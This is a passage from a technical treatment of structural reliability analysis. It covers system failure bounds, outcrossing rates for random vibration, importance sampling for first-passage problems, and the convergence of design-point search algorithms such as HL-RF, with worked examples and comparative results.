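The upper bound uses only one earlier mode j. The probability that Fᵢ occurs without any earlier mode is at most the probability that it occurs without Fⱼ, which is pᵢ − pᵢⱼ, where pᵢⱼ is the probability that both occur. The bound is tightest for the j with the largest pᵢⱼ.

For the lower bound, subtract the joint probabilities with all earlier modes. This may subtract the same event several times, so the result may be too low, but it can be replaced with zero if it is negative. Together,

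p₁ + Σ max(pᵢ − Σ pᵢⱼ, 0) ≤ p ≤ Σ pᵢ − Σ max pᵢⱼ,

where j always runs over the modes before i. The result can depend on the numbering, so it is worth trying several orders.

For two modes, both bounds equal the exact value. The table shows these bounds for ten modes with β = 3 and the same correlation between every pair. The simple bounds are 0.0013 and 0.0135 in every row.

| Correlation | Lower bound | Upper bound | Exact probability |
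|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01342 | 0.01348 | 0.01342 |
| 0.5 | 0.0098 | 0.0128 | 0.0110 |
| 0.9 | 0.0022 | 0.0080 | 0.0047 |

In *System Reliability Bounding by Conditioning*, Ditlevsen (1982) considers the bounds very narrow if most correlations are below about 0.5 and the system is highly reliable. For higher correlations, he proposes conditioning. In the two-beam example, this would mean fixing the shared load so that the beams' failures become independent, then averaging over the load.

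The upper bound subtracts the joint failure probability of one pair of modes for each mode after the first, and these pairs link all the modes in a tree. Hunter and Worsley's bound uses the tree that gives the lowest upper bound. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020) gives an example with four events where the pairwise probabilities allow an even tighter bound.

### The multinormal approximation and linear programming

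One can also use all the correlations at once. The variables Y₁, …, Yₘ are jointly normal with correlation matrix R, so if B is the vector of reliability indices,

p ≈ 1 − Φₘ(B; R) for a series system, and

p ≈ Φₘ(−B; R) for a parallel system,

where Φₘ is the m-dimensional normal distribution function. Haukaas (2024), in *System Reliability*, derives the parallel form and credits it to a 1983 paper by Hohenbichler and Rackwitz. It is exact if every boundary is flat in standard normal space.

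When the boundaries are curved, the engineer must choose where to linearise them. *FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes* (Papaioannou and Straub, 2024) recommends linearising at each mode's own design point for a series system and at the joint design point for a parallel system. A parallel system fails only where all the failure sets overlap, and a tangent plane taken elsewhere may fit the boundaries poorly there.

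The series formula also applies to a single component with several design points. The component that fails at 3 and at −3.2 has two tangent planes with a correlation of −1, and the formula gives the correct failure probability of 0.00204.

Computing Φₘ becomes harder as m grows, and the correlations may be unknown. Song and Der Kiureghian's *Bounds on System Reliability by Linear Programming* (2003) shows how to bound the failure probability of any system from whatever information is available. The method treats the probability of each of the 2ᵐ combinations of failed and working components as an unknown. The unknowns cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Each known component or joint probability adds a linear equation, and the system's failure probability is the sum of the unknowns for the combinations in which it fails. Linear programming then finds the smallest and largest possible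 values of that sum.

Suppose a platform hangs from three cables and falls if any two break. Each cable breaks with probability 0.00135. From this information alone, the platform's failure probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.0020. The maximum is higher than the probability for a single cable because the cables might always break in pairs. If we also know that the probability of both cables breaking is 0.000082 for each pair, the range narrows to between 0.000082 and 0.00025.

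With twenty components, the linear program has about a million unknowns. Chang and Mori (2014), in *A Study of System Reliability Analysis Using Linear Programming*, propose a relaxed version to avoid this exponential growth, while *Linear Programming by Delayed Column Generation for Bounds on Reliability* uses an algorithm that adds unknowns only as needed.

### From one instant to a period

A structure that must withstand a sequence of loads is a series system with one mode per load. Ditlevsen and Madsen give an example in which independent loads all act on the same uncertain resistance. The reliability index is 5 for one load, 4.04 for 100 loads and 2.88 for 10,000. The failure probability rises from 0.0000003 to 0.002, even though the nearest failure point in the full space of inputs stays at a distance of 5.

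The shared resistance gives each pair of modes a correlation of 0.2. Ignoring this correlation lowers the calculated reliability index for 10,000 loads to 2.76, which is slightly too pessimistic. *Reliability of Structures and Structural Systems* proves that the risk per load falls as a structure survives more loads, since survival is evidence of strength. Assuming a constant risk therefore errs on the safe side.

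Wind and earthquake loads vary continuously, so they don't divide naturally into a countable set of separate loads. It is better to count how often the process crosses from the safe set into the failure set. The expected number of these crossings per unit of time is the outcrossing rate, ν⁺. Summing the instantaneous failure probabilities over short time steps counts the same failure at many neighbouring instants, so the sum grows without limit as the steps get shorter.

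A structure fails during a period of length T if it has already failed at the start or if at least one crossing occurs. The probability of at least one crossing cannot exceed the expected number of crossings, so

p(0, T) ≤ p₀ + E[N],

where p₀ is the failure probability at the start and N is the number of crossings. If the rate is constant, E[N] = ν⁺T.

### Rice's formula

Let X(t) be a normal process with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The process is stationary, meaning its statistical properties do not change over time. Failure occurs when X rises above a threshold z.

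Consider a short interval Δt. If the process is rising at speed v, it crosses the threshold during the interval only if it starts less than vΔt below it. The probability of this, for speeds near v, is vΔt multiplied by the joint density f(z, v) of position and speed. Adding up all positive speeds and dividing by Δt gives

ν⁺ = ∫ v f(z, v) dv, taken from v = 0 to infinity.

The variance of a stationary process is constant, which implies that X and its speed at the same instant are uncorrelated. Since they are jointly normal, they are also independent, and the joint density is a product. If the speed has standard deviation s, its part of the integral is s/√(2π), so

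ν⁺ = [s/√(2π)] × [1/(σ√(2π))] exp(−z²/(2σ²)) = ν₀ exp(−β²/2),

where β = z/σ and ν₀ = s/(2πσ). Setting β to zero shows that ν₀ is the rate at which the process crosses its own mean from below, which is its mean frequency. The formula requires s to be finite, so it does not apply to processes that are too jagged to have a speed.

A process with a mean frequency of 1 Hz and β = 4.5 crosses the threshold at a rate of exp(−10.125) = 0.0000401 per second, so the expected number of crossings over 600 seconds is 0.024. This is about 7,000 times the failure probability at one instant, Φ(−4.5) = 0.0000034. Reducing the expected number of crossings over the same period to 0.0000034 would require raising the threshold from 4.5 to 6.16 standard deviations. A reliability index therefore means little without a stated period, which is why design codes distinguish between one-year and 50-year targets.

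The bound is close to the true probability when repeated crossings are rare. *Efficient computation of extreme excursion probabilities for dynamical systems* (2020) cites a result that Rice's formula is accurate to a faster-than-exponential degree for smooth normal processes. But for this process, the bound is uninformative after about seven hours, when the expected number of crossings exceeds 1.

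Checking only selected instants gives a lower bound on the failure probability, about 0.002 for 600 nearly independent instants one second apart. For structures with several linear limit states, *Gaussian Outcrossings from Safe Convex Polyhedrons* combines an upper bound on the outcrossing rate with a lower bound from optimally chosen instants.

### Clustered crossings

To obtain an estimate instead of a bound, engineers often assume that crossings occur independently, so that their number follows a Poisson distribution. Then

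p(0, T) ≈ 1 − (1 − p₀) exp(−ν⁺T),

which gives 0.0238 for the 600 seconds. Muscolino, Santoro and Sofi (2016) make this assumption when they bound the reliability of linear structures whose parameters are known only to lie within intervals.

Crossings cluster if the process is close to a single frequency, because a lightly damped structure that exceeds the threshold in one cycle will probably exceed it again in the next. The expected number of crossings stays the same, but fewer time intervals contain any. The Poisson formula assumes that crossings are independent, so it overestimates the failure probability.

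Vanmarcke published a correction in 1975. It is based on the envelope, a smooth curve that follows the peaks of the process. Each excursion of the envelope above the threshold counts as one cluster, except those in which the process itself never reaches the threshold. For a single upper threshold, the corrected rate is

ν⁺ [1 − exp(−√(2π) qβ)] / [1 − exp(−β²/2)],

where q measures bandwidth on a scale from 0, for a single frequency, to 1. The denominator accounts for the requirement that the envelope starts below the threshold, and is almost exactly 1 when β = 4.5.

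An oscillator with 5 per cent damping under white noise, a load with equal power at all frequencies, has a q of about 0.25. The correction then lowers the 600-second failure probability from 0.0238 to 0.0224. With damping just under 1 per cent, q is 0.1 and the corrected probability is 0.0161. The correction shrinks as β increases, because excursions above a very high threshold rarely last more than one cycle.

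An uncertain threshold also makes crossings dependent. Suppose the threshold in the 1 Hz example is random, with a mean of 4.5σ and a standard deviation of 0.5σ, but constant over time. The expected number of crossings rises to 0.163, because low thresholds are crossed very often. Putting this average into the Poisson formula gives a failure probability of 0.150. The correct procedure is to apply the formula to each possible threshold and average the results, which gives 0.098.

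### PHI2: a crossing as a parallel system

Rice's formula needs the joint density of a process and its speed, which is hard to find when g depends on many random inputs as well as on time. Ditlevsen and Madsen define the outcrossing rate more generally as the limit of

(1/Δt) P(safe at t and failed at t + Δt)

as Δt approaches zero. This is the failure probability of a parallel system with two components, "safe now" and "failed a moment later". The PHI2 method, which Andrieu-Renaud, Sudret and Lemaire published in 2004, calculates it with the system formula from the first half of this discussion.

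The engineer runs FORM at both instants. Reversing the sign of g at the earlier instant turns "safe" into a failure event, with reliability index −β(t) and direction −α(t). The outcrossing rate is then approximately

ν⁺ ≈ Φ₂(β(t), −β(t + Δt); −α(t)·α(t + Δt))/Δt,

where Φ₂, which gives the method its name, is the two-dimensional normal distribution function.

For the 1 Hz process with Δt = 0.01 seconds, both indices are 4.5 and the inner product of the directions is 0.998. The parallel system's probability is 3.99 × 10⁻⁷, so the rate is 3.99 × 10⁻⁵ per second, within 0.5% of Rice's value.

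The time step needs care. With Δt = 0.1 seconds and an inner product of 0.81, the rate is 26 per cent too low, partly because the process can cross and return within the step. With Δt = 0.0001 seconds, the inner product differs from 1 by only 0.0000002, and a small error in either design point can ruin the result. Sudret later avoided the choice by taking the limit analytically. For constant β, his formula reduces to

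ν⁺ = ‖α′(t)‖ φ(β)/√(2π),

where α′(t) is the rate at which the importance direction turns. For the 1 Hz process, ‖α′‖ = 2π per second, which gives Rice's result exactly.

PHI2 can include uncertain strengths and gradual deterioration, and it needs no tools beyond FORM. However, it shares FORM's errors at curved boundaries, and because it computes a crossing rate, clustering of crossings remains a problem.

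The definition of failure for a redundant structure also depends on whether its components must fail at the same time. *Time-Variant System Reliability with Infinite Delay Based on Girsanov's Transformation* (2022) counts a parallel system as failed if every component exceeds its threshold at some time in the period, even if not simultaneously. This is appropriate when damage is permanent. If components recover, the engineer needs the rate at which the process enters the region where all components exceed their thresholds at once.

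### The most probable load history

For a linear structure under a normal random load, the design points have a closed form. The engineer divides the load history into n time steps and writes it in terms of independent standard normal variables u. The response at step i is a linear function aᵢ·u, so the limit state function for a threshold c is c − aᵢ·u. The boundary is flat, and

βᵢ = c/‖aᵢ‖ and uᵢ* = c aᵢ/‖aᵢ‖².

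The design point uᵢ* represents a complete load history, called the design-point excitation. It is the most probable load that brings the response to the threshold at step i.

Under white noise, aᵢ is proportional to the structure's response to a single short impulse, run backwards in time. For an oscillator with a natural frequency of 2 Hz and 5 per cent damping, the impulse response gradually dies down, so the design-point excitation oscillates at 2 Hz and grows by about 37 per cent per cycle until the moment of failure. Early pushes are weak because damping would remove most of their effect before failure.

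One impulse calculation gives the coefficients for every step, so no search is needed. The structure fails during the period if its response exceeds the threshold at any step, so it is a series system with n flat boundaries. *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) describes standard importance sampling as inefficient for such first-passage problems, partly because the load history has so many dimensions. In 2001, Au and Beck found a far more efficient version for linear structures.

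Their sampling density is a mixture, like those over several design points, but each component is the ideal density for one step. To draw a sample, the engineer chooses a step i with probability proportional to pᵢ = Φ(−βᵢ), draws a standard normal vector, and replaces its component along αᵢ = aᵢ/‖aᵢ‖ with a value drawn from the normal tail beyond βᵢ. Every sample therefore fails. If Z is the sum of all the pᵢ and k(u) is the number of steps at which load history u exceeds the threshold, the mixture has density

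h(u) = φ(u) k(u)/Z,

and the weight φ(u)/h(u) is simply Z/k(u).

Z is the simple upper bound for a series system, and dividing by k(u) corrects for counting the same load history several times. For the 1 Hz process with steps of 0.02 seconds, Z is 30,000 × 0.0000034 = 0.102. An excursion above the threshold lasts 0.085 seconds on average, or about four steps, so Z is roughly four times the true probability. No weight can exceed Z, so this method cannot produce the huge weights that make sampling around a single design point unreliable.

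*Surface decomposition method for sensitivity analysis of first-passage dynamic reliability* (Xian, Cheung and Su, 2025) tested Au and Beck's method on the 2 Hz oscillator under 20 seconds of random ground motion, with 1,000 time steps and 1,000 random variables. The third column gives the number of evaluations needed for a 10 per cent error, where one evaluation means checking one load history at every step. The fourth gives the number plain Monte Carlo would need, calculated from the failure probability.

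| Threshold (m) | Failure probability | Au and Beck | Plain Monte Carlo | Surface decomposition, two sensitivities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.013 | 0.0031 | 35 | 33,000 | 714 |
| 0.016 | 0.000019 | 30 | 5.2 million | 501 |
| 0.018 | 0.00000039 | 23 | 260 million | 326 |
| 0.020 | 0.0000000040 | 20 | 25 billion | 252 |

The method needs less computation as failure becomes rarer, because the failure sets for different steps overlap less and k(u) varies less. Two other methods that exploit linearity gave similar probabilities with 11 to 32 evaluations.

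The last column covers the harder problem of estimating how the failure probability changes with a design parameter such as damping. A small change in the parameter moves the failure boundary slightly, so the derivative of the probability is an integral over that boundary. The boundary consists of flat pieces, one for each step and monitored response, that meet at sharp edges. Xian and colleagues integrate over each piece separately. They choose a plane with probability proportional to Φ(−βᵢ), project a normally distributed random point onto it, and count the point only if no other limit state has failed there. The same samples can be used for every design parameter, because the parameters affect only the quantity averaged over the samples.

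The results agreed well with those from finite differences, which needed between 136,000 and 1.28 million evaluations per parameter for the oscillator. In a model of a four-storey building with 56 dampers, 502 evaluations gave all 56 sensitivities. Strengthening the dampers on one side of the building reduced the failure probability, but strengthening those on the other side increased it, probably because movement at the first side governed failure. This difference could not be inferred from the failure probability alone. Increasing the number of random variables from 1,000 to 10,000 did not affect the amount of computation, but increasing the number of time steps did.

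The methods need so little computation only when the structure is linear and the load is normally distributed. Wind load is not, because its force grows with the square of wind speed. *First-passage reliability sensitivity analysis of linear systems subjected to non-Gaussian wind excitations* (Xian, Cheung and Su, 2026) keeps the squared term, which turns the flat boundaries into quadratic ones. For a 20-storey braced frame in a 400-second storm, the estimated failure probability was 0.0045. Dropping the squared term, as is common in practice, lowered the estimate to 0.0000003, a factor of about 15,000.

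The method must find the design point of each quadratic boundary numerically. FORM's probabilities for the individual steps differed considerably from the sampled ones, but the method uses FORM's values only to decide which steps to sample more often, so their errors do not bias the result. For the frame, 51 evaluations gave the sensitivities to all 200 braces.

Nonlinear structures are harder because their response is generally not an explicit function of the load history. Xian and colleagues suggest replacing a mildly nonlinear structure with an equivalent linear one, though this loses some accuracy. To keep the original structure, the engineer has to search for the design-point excitations, running a new simulation for each load history tried.

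## How well search algorithms find the design point

FORM, SORM and design-point importance sampling all start from the design point, u*. It has a closed form for a linear structure under a normally distributed load, but in most other problems an algorithm has to search for it. Each step of the search may require a full structural simulation, and if the search stops at the wrong point, the error carries into every later calculation.

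### The HL-RF step

The problem is to minimise ½‖u‖² subject to G(u) = 0. At a solution, u lies on the failure boundary and is parallel to the gradient ∇G.

The standard algorithm, HL-RF, takes its name from Hasofer and Lind, who proposed it in 1974, and from Rackwitz and Fiessler, who extended it to non-normal inputs in 1978. At the current point uₖ it replaces G with its tangent,

G(u) ≈ G(uₖ) + ∇G(uₖ)·(u − uₖ).

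Setting the tangent to zero gives a plane perpendicular to ∇G(uₖ). The point of this plane nearest the origin must be a multiple of the gradient, t∇G(uₖ), and solving for t gives the next point:

uₖ₊₁ = [∇G(uₖ)·uₖ − G(uₖ)] ∇G(uₖ)/‖∇G(uₖ)‖².

(DeepFool, an algorithm that looks for small changes to an input that fool a neural network, repeats a similar step.)

For the beam with g = R − S, HL-RF reaches the design point in one step because G is linear. If the engineer writes g = R/S − 1 instead, HL-RF takes three steps from the mean point.

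| Step | R | S | Distance from origin | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160.0 | 100.0 | 0 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 149.2 | 130.7 | 2.12 | 0.141 |
| 2 | 140.6 | 139.4 | 2.94 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 138.5 | 138.5 | 3.00 | 0.000 |

The distance after the first step, 2.12, equals Cornell's index for this form of g, because both are computed from the tangent at the mean point.

### Why the steps can cycle

The beam's boundary is flat. On a curved boundary, suppose that the current point is a small distance v to one side of the design point, in a direction with curvature κ. The gradient there is tilted by an angle of about κv. HL-RF places the next point at a distance of about β along this tilted direction, so the new sideways error is approximately

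−βκv.

The search therefore converges near the design point only if βκ lies between −1 and 1 in every direction. At a true nearest point βκ cannot be below −1, so the search diverges when the boundary curves away from the origin strongly enough that βκ exceeds 1. The error then changes sign at each step and grows.

For example, suppose a system fails when u₁ − 0.5u₂² ≥ 3. The design point is (3, 0) and βκ is 3. Starting from (0, 1), HL-RF moves to (1.25, −1.25), then (0.87, 1.08), then (1.11, −1.20), and eventually alternates between (1, 1.15) and (1, −1.15), both in the safe region. A program that stopped after 100 steps and reported the last point's distance from the origin as β would give 1.53 instead of 3, and a failure probability nearly 50 times the FORM value.

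### Merit functions, damping and quadratic programming

The cycle continues because HL-RF never checks whether a step has improved anything. Zhang and Der Kiureghian, in *Two Improved Algorithms for Reliability Analysis* (1995), add such a check. Their improved HL-RF keeps the direction d from the current point to the HL-RF point, but judges each step by a merit function that combines distance from the origin with distance from the boundary:

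m(u) = ½‖u‖² + c|G(u)|.

The algorithm first tries the full step. If m falls by less than a set fraction of the decrease predicted from its slope (the Armijo rule), the algorithm shortens the step, usually by half, and tries again.

This only works if m decreases along d for short enough steps. The slope of m in that direction is

−[‖u‖² − (u·∇G)²/‖∇G‖²] − |G| [c + sign(G) u·∇G/‖∇G‖²].

The first bracket is never negative, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second is positive whenever c exceeds ‖u‖/‖∇G‖. The slope is therefore negative unless u lies on the boundary and is parallel to the gradient.

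In the cycling example with c = 5, the merit function m is 14.5 at both (1, 1.15) and (1, −1.15), so the algorithm rejects the full step between them. The half step leads to (1, 0), where m is 10.5. From there, the full HL-RF step reaches the design point (3, 0), where m is 4.5.

An earlier modification by Liu and Der Kiureghian used a merit function that contained ∇G, so it needed a new gradient at every trial point. This function could also have minima that were not solutions.

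A simpler remedy is to take only a fraction λ of every step, which multiplies the sideways error by 1 − λ(1 + βκ) instead of −βκ. In the example, any λ below 0.5 prevents the cycle. The search then approaches the boundary more slowly, because each step covers only a fraction λ of the remaining distance. The stability transformation method, which Yang and colleagues took from chaos control, generalises this damping by multiplying the shortened step by a matrix that can also swap or reverse its components. Roudak and colleagues (2022) list this method among many repairs, along with a finite-step-length method that turns into HL-RF as its step parameter becomes very large.

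Sequential quadratic programming addresses the cause by minimising a quadratic model that includes the curvature of G, which it usually estimates from successive gradients. Near the design point, the correct sideways step is the HL-RF step divided by 1 + βκ. HL-RF in effect uses a divisor of 1, but the correct divisor in the example is 4.

### What the comparative tests found

Liu and Der Kiureghian compared five search algorithms in *Structural Safety* in 1991, building on their 1986 work, *Optimization Algorithms for Structural Reliability Analysis*. They tested HL-RF, their modification of it, gradient projection, sequential quadratic programming and an augmented Lagrangian method, which solves a series of unconstrained problems with a changing penalty for leaving the boundary. According to Santos, Matioli and Beck (2012), in *New Optimization Algorithms for Structural Reliability Analysis*,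 HL-RF and the augmented Lagrangian method were unreliable, and sequential quadratic programming and modified HL-RF were the most efficient.

Zhang and Der Kiureghian compared the improved algorithm with the modified one on two problems. On a polynomial with four inputs, where plain HL-RF does not converge, the improved algorithm used 17 evaluations of g and 7 gradients, while the modified one used 15 of each. On an elastic plate with 20 random variables, the improved algorithm used 8 evaluations and 4 gradients, while the modified one used 21 of each. If every gradient came from forward differences, the plate would require 88 evaluations in total with the improved algorithm and 441 with the modified one.

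Santos and colleagues ran a larger test on 25 problems from the literature. By their count, HL-RF solved 18, the improved HL-RF solved 22, and their own variant of it solved 23. Three augmented Lagrangian methods, two of them new, solved all 25. For some of these problems, the table gives the number of evaluations of g before the slash and the number of gradient evaluations after it.

| Problem | HL-RF | Improved HL-RF | New HL-RF variant | Augmented Lagrangian (Bertsekas penalty) |
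|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of cubes, means 10 and 10 | 8/8 | 15/8 | 15/15 | 31/31 |
| Sum of cubes, means 10 and 9.9 | failed | 133/33 | 133/133 | 55/55 |
| Linear function with small ripples | failed | failed | 2,022/2,022 | 190/190 |
| Building frame, 21 inputs | 4/4 | 7/4 | 12/12 | 73/73 |
| Water network, 31 nodes | failed | failed | failed | 85/85 |

When HL-RF converges, it usually requires the least computation. The first two rows show that its convergence can be fragile. The two problems differ only in one mean, but HL-RF finds the design point of the first in seven steps. On the second, where β is 2.23, it is still at a distance of 1.17 after 100 steps. In the first problem βκ is about 7.6, so HL-RF should diverge there too. It converges because the problem is symmetric and the search starts on the line of symmetry, so there is no sideways error to grow.

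The line search also has a weakness, which appears in the problem with ripples. Improved HL-RF evaluated g 97,175 times there without meeting the stopping rule, although its β was correct to three decimal places.

These success rates do not estimate how often an algorithm would fail in practice, because the 25 problems are not a random sample of engineering problems. Five of HL-RF's seven failures occurred on problems taken from Liu and Der Kiureghian, Wang and Grandhi, and Santosh and colleagues, who had all proposed modifications of HL-RF and so had reason to publish cases where the original fails. By contrast, HL-RF needs only one step from the mean point on seven of the 25 problems. Santos and colleagues also ran improved HL-RF with a penalty factor of 10, the value chosen for their own variant, rather than the 2 that Zhang and Der Kiureghian suggest. Santos and colleagues acknowledge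 that such a limited set of problems does not allow definitive conclusions.

A single failure is stronger evidence than a success rate, because anyone can rerun it and it refutes a claim of general convergence. The evaluation counts are also useful evidence about the particular problems tested. But the more recent literature is still mostly new repairs tested by their inventors. *Introducing conjugate gradient optimization for modified HL-RF method* claims to eliminate the instability, while Ghorbanzadeh, Homami and Shahrouzi (2023), in *Estalishing a nonlinear optimization method for structural reliability analysis*, still give it as their reason for proposing another algorithm.

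### Converging to the wrong point

Santos and colleagues counted a run as solved if it met the stopping rule, which requires a point on the boundary whose position vector is parallel to the gradient. The nearest failure point satisfies this rule, but other points can too.

Their second problem shows the difference. In rotated coordinates s and t, its limit state function is

G = 3 − s − t².

At the origin the gradient points along s, so HL-RF lands on (3, 0) in its first step and stops there. All six algorithms return β = 3. But the boundary bends towards the origin on both sides of that point, and its nearest points, (0.5, 1.58) and (0.5, −1.58), are only 1.66 from the origin. The failure probability is 0.105, nearly 80 times the FORM estimate of 0.00135 for β = 3.

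Starting at t = 0.1 instead of t = 0 avoids the error, and HL-RF then reaches one of the two nearest points in four steps. Computing the curvature would also reveal the error, because βκ is −6 at (3, 0), a value it cannot have at a nearest point.

Another problem involves the product of two normal inputs with equal coefficients of variation. The three HL-RF algorithms report β = 5.43, while the augmented Lagrangian methods find the nearest points, at 5.33. If success means finding the nearest failure point instead of meeting the stopping rule, improved HL-RF and the new variant each solve at most 21 of the 25 problems, so the new variant's advantage disappears. Both fail on these two problems, but improved HL-RF is now credited with the one with ripples. One of the augmented Lagrangian methods fails on a further problem, for which it reports β = 1.72 while the others find a point at about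 1.37.

The harder case is a local minimum, a point that is nearer to the origin than all its neighbours but not the nearest overall. The gradient and curvature there do not distinguish it from the global minimum. The lecture chapter *Numerical optimization algorithms* notes that even a search that has found the global optimum cannot confirm it, and recommends repeating the search from different starting points. Betz, in *Multiple design points*, a development note for reliability software, records a finite element example in which starting from the mean leads to the wrong design point. For networks built from piecewise linear functions, an exact search can sometimes determine whether a point is the nearest overall.

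Der Kiureghian and Dakessian proposed a more systematic approach in 1998. After finding a design point u₁*, the engineer adds a bulge to the limit state function around it:

B(u) = s(r² − ‖u − u₁*‖²)² within a distance r of u₁*, and zero elsewhere.

The bulge raises G near u₁*, which pushes the boundary there away from the origin. A new search on G + B can then find a different design point. The engineer adds a bulge around that one too and repeats the search.

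For example, the limit state function of the component that fails at 3 and at −3.2 can be written as G = (3 − u)(u + 3.2). Once a search has found 3, adding a bulge with r = 3.3 and s = 0.4 moves the upper failure limit from 3 to about 5.1 and reverses the slope at the origin. When HL-RF restarts from the origin, it moves to −1.24, −4.88, −3.49 and −3.21, and converges to −3.2. The series-system formula can then combine the two design points.

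A bulge that is too small leaves the search in the same region, and one that is too large may cover a neighbouring design point. A bulge can also create a false design point near its edge, so the engineer has to check every candidate against the original G. The method never proves that no further design points remain.

*Systems Reliability With Multiple Design Points Through Evolutionary Strategies* (2003) instead finds approximate design points with an evolutionary algorithm, which improves a population of trial points by random variation and selection. HL-RF then refines each approximate design point. This method explores more widely than a single search but needs more evaluations of g.

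### Nonlinear finite element models

Convergence proofs for improved HL-RF assume that G is differentiable and that the computer can evaluate it at every point the search tries. In *Strategies for finding the design point in non-linear finite element reliability analysis*, Haukaas and Der Kiureghian (2006) identify two serious obstacles: some material models make the gradient discontinuous, and the search may try points so far inside the failure set that the finite element program cannot find a solution.

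When the model represents steel by two straight lines, one for elastic behaviour and a flatter one after yielding, the gradient of g jumps whenever another part of the structure yields. This puts a kink in the failure boundary. In *Finite element structural response sensitivity and reliability analyses using smooth versus non-smooth material models*, Barbato and Conte (2006) examined a steel frame with a random horizontal load and a random yield force. The frame failed if its roof moved more than 42.5 millimetres, an unrealistically low limit that they chose to place the design point on a kink. β is negative because the frame already fails at the mean inputs.

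| Steel model | β | Failure probability | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt yielding | −1.29 | 0.910 (exact) | no convergence |
| Smooth, sharp transition | −1.32 | 0.907 (FORM) | 11 |
| Smooth, gradual transition | −1.44 | 0.925 (FORM) | 7 |

With abrupt yielding, improved HL-RF cycled through the same three points after about ten iterations. Two general-purpose optimisation programs had the same difficulty, so the line search of improved HL-RF was not the cause. For limits outside the range from 42.22 to 43.07 millimetres, the design point lay on a flat part of the boundary and the kinks did not interfere with the search.

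Smoothing the material model makes the search easier but can change the answer. In an earthquake analysis of the same frame, Barbato and Conte estimated the outcrossing rate at one instant as 21 per second with the gradual transition and 58 per second with the sharp one. The search failed for abrupt yielding, so there is no reference value for judging which estimate is closer.

Haukaas and Der Kiureghian recommend smooth or smoothed material models, including the Bouc–Wen model, which describes yielding with a differential equation. Barbato and Conte caution that the Bouc–Wen model can produce physically impossible results. Haukaas and Der Kiureghian also prove that sudden elastic unloading does not make the gradient discontinuous, so only the onset of yielding needs smoothing.

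Overshooting, by contrast, occurs because the tangent at the mean inputs overestimates the change in inputs needed to cause failure. The structure usually behaves elastically there, and its displacement grows slowly as the inputs worsen. Displacement grows much faster once the structure yields, so the full step lands far beyond the boundary.

*Finite Element Reliability Methods in Earthquake Engineering Practice* (Haukaas, 2004) describes a truss with 392 random variables that fails if its top moves more than 500 millimetres. The search evaluated g at seven points, three of which the Armijo rule rejected for overshooting. The finite element program computed the gradients directly from differentiated equations, whereas forward differences would have taken about 2,750 simulations for the same seven points.

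FORM estimated the truss's failure probability at 0.029, while 1,000 importance samples around the design point gave 0.045, with a coefficient of variation of 6.5 per cent. Finding the design point of a large nonlinear model can thus take little computation even when the shape of the failure boundary makes FORM inaccurate.

The Armijo rule can reject an overshooting point only if the program returns a value there. The simulation may fail instead, so Haukaas and Der Kiureghian modify the search to keep trial points from going too far into the failure set. Haukaas also suggests raising the displacement limit gradually and starting each search from the previous design point. In *Strategies for finding the design point under bounded random variables*, Beck and Ávila da S. (2016) warn that the transformation to standard normal space may also fail when a step pushes a bounded input past its limit.

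When gradients are unavailable or unreliable, sampling can replace them. Malakzadeh and Daei (2020), in *Hybrid FORM-Sampling simulation method for finding design point and importance vector*, locate the design point by importance sampling, adjusting the spread of the samples in stages and using a fast neural-network approximation of g. Gerasimov and Vořechovský (2023), in *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition*, do not search for the design point. Their method divides the input space into cells and uses only whether each tested point is safe or failed, so it still works when g has jumps. However, it is most effective with up to eight inputs, while the gradient-based search handled 392 for the truss.

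## Line sampling, directional simulation and tests in many dimensions

A search for the design point also gives the importance direction α. Line sampling uses only this direction, and directional simulation uses neither the direction nor the point. The difference matters most in problems with hundreds or thousands of inputs, where researchers disagree about whether the design point is still useful.

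### Line sampling

Any point u in standard normal space splits into a distance t = α·u along the importance direction and a position v in the hyperplane through the origin perpendicular to α. The two parts are independent, and t is a standard normal variable.

To draw a line, the engineer draws a random u, removes its component along α to get v, and moves along v + tα until g reaches zero, at distance b(v). If everything beyond this crossing fails and everything before it is safe, a point on the line fails with probability Φ(−b(v)). The average over N lines estimates the failure probability:

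p ≈ (1/N) Σ Φ(−b(vᵢ)).

In a doctoral thesis, Chiron (2023) traces line sampling to Hohenbichler and Rackwitz, who used similar lines to refine SORM. Line sampling is simpler because it needs no curvatures. Xian and colleagues use the same split to integrate over the quadratic boundaries of their wind-loaded frame.

If the boundary is flat and perpendicular to α, b(v) equals β on every line. Every line then gives Φ(−β), so the variance is zero and one line is enough. For the system that fails when u₁ + 0.1u₂² ≥ 3, the distance is 3 − 0.1u₂², which varies slightly between lines. Reaching a 10 per cent error takes about 110 lines, each requiring a short search for the crossing, compared with about 1,000 samples around the design point.

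### The cost of a wrong direction

The estimate is unbiased for any direction, as long as the search finds every crossing, but a poor direction increases the variance. Suppose the engineer of the two-variable beam draws lines parallel to the load axis. This amounts to sampling a resistance at random and calculating exactly how likely the load is to exceed it. The direction is 37 degrees off, and reaching a 10 per cent error takes about 1,850 lines instead of one.

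For a flat boundary and an angle θ between the chosen direction and α, the squared coefficient of variation is

δ² = [Φ₂(−β, −β; sin²θ)/Φ(−β)² − 1]/N,

where Φ₂ is again the two-dimensional normal distribution function. The correlation sin²θ arises because two points on the same line share the position v, which now supplies a fraction sin²θ of the variance of α·u.

| Angle between the chosen direction and α | Lines for 10% error, β = 3 | Lines for 10% error, β = 4 |
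|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 10° | 37 | 69 |
| 20° | 210 | 560 |
| 30° | 820 | 3,700 |
| 45° | 4,400 | 48,000 |
| 90° | 74,000 | 3.2 million |

At 90 degrees the lines run parallel to the boundary, so each one is either entirely safe or entirely failed, and the method becomes plain Monte Carlo. Small errors in the components of α add up when there are many inputs. With 1,000 inputs, an error of 0.01 in every component can turn the direction by about 18 degrees.

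A second failure region is more dangerous than a moderate error in the angle. Suppose a system fails when either u₁ or u₂ reaches 3, and the engineer draws lines parallel to u₁. A line meets the second region only if its u₂ is at least 3, which happens on average once in 740 lines. About 87 per cent of runs with 100 lines therefore return exactly 0.00135, half the true probability, with an apparent error of zero. Chiron describes a remedy that assigns every point in the space to its nearest design point and adds up the separate probabilities, but it works only for design points that have already been found.

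### Directional simulation

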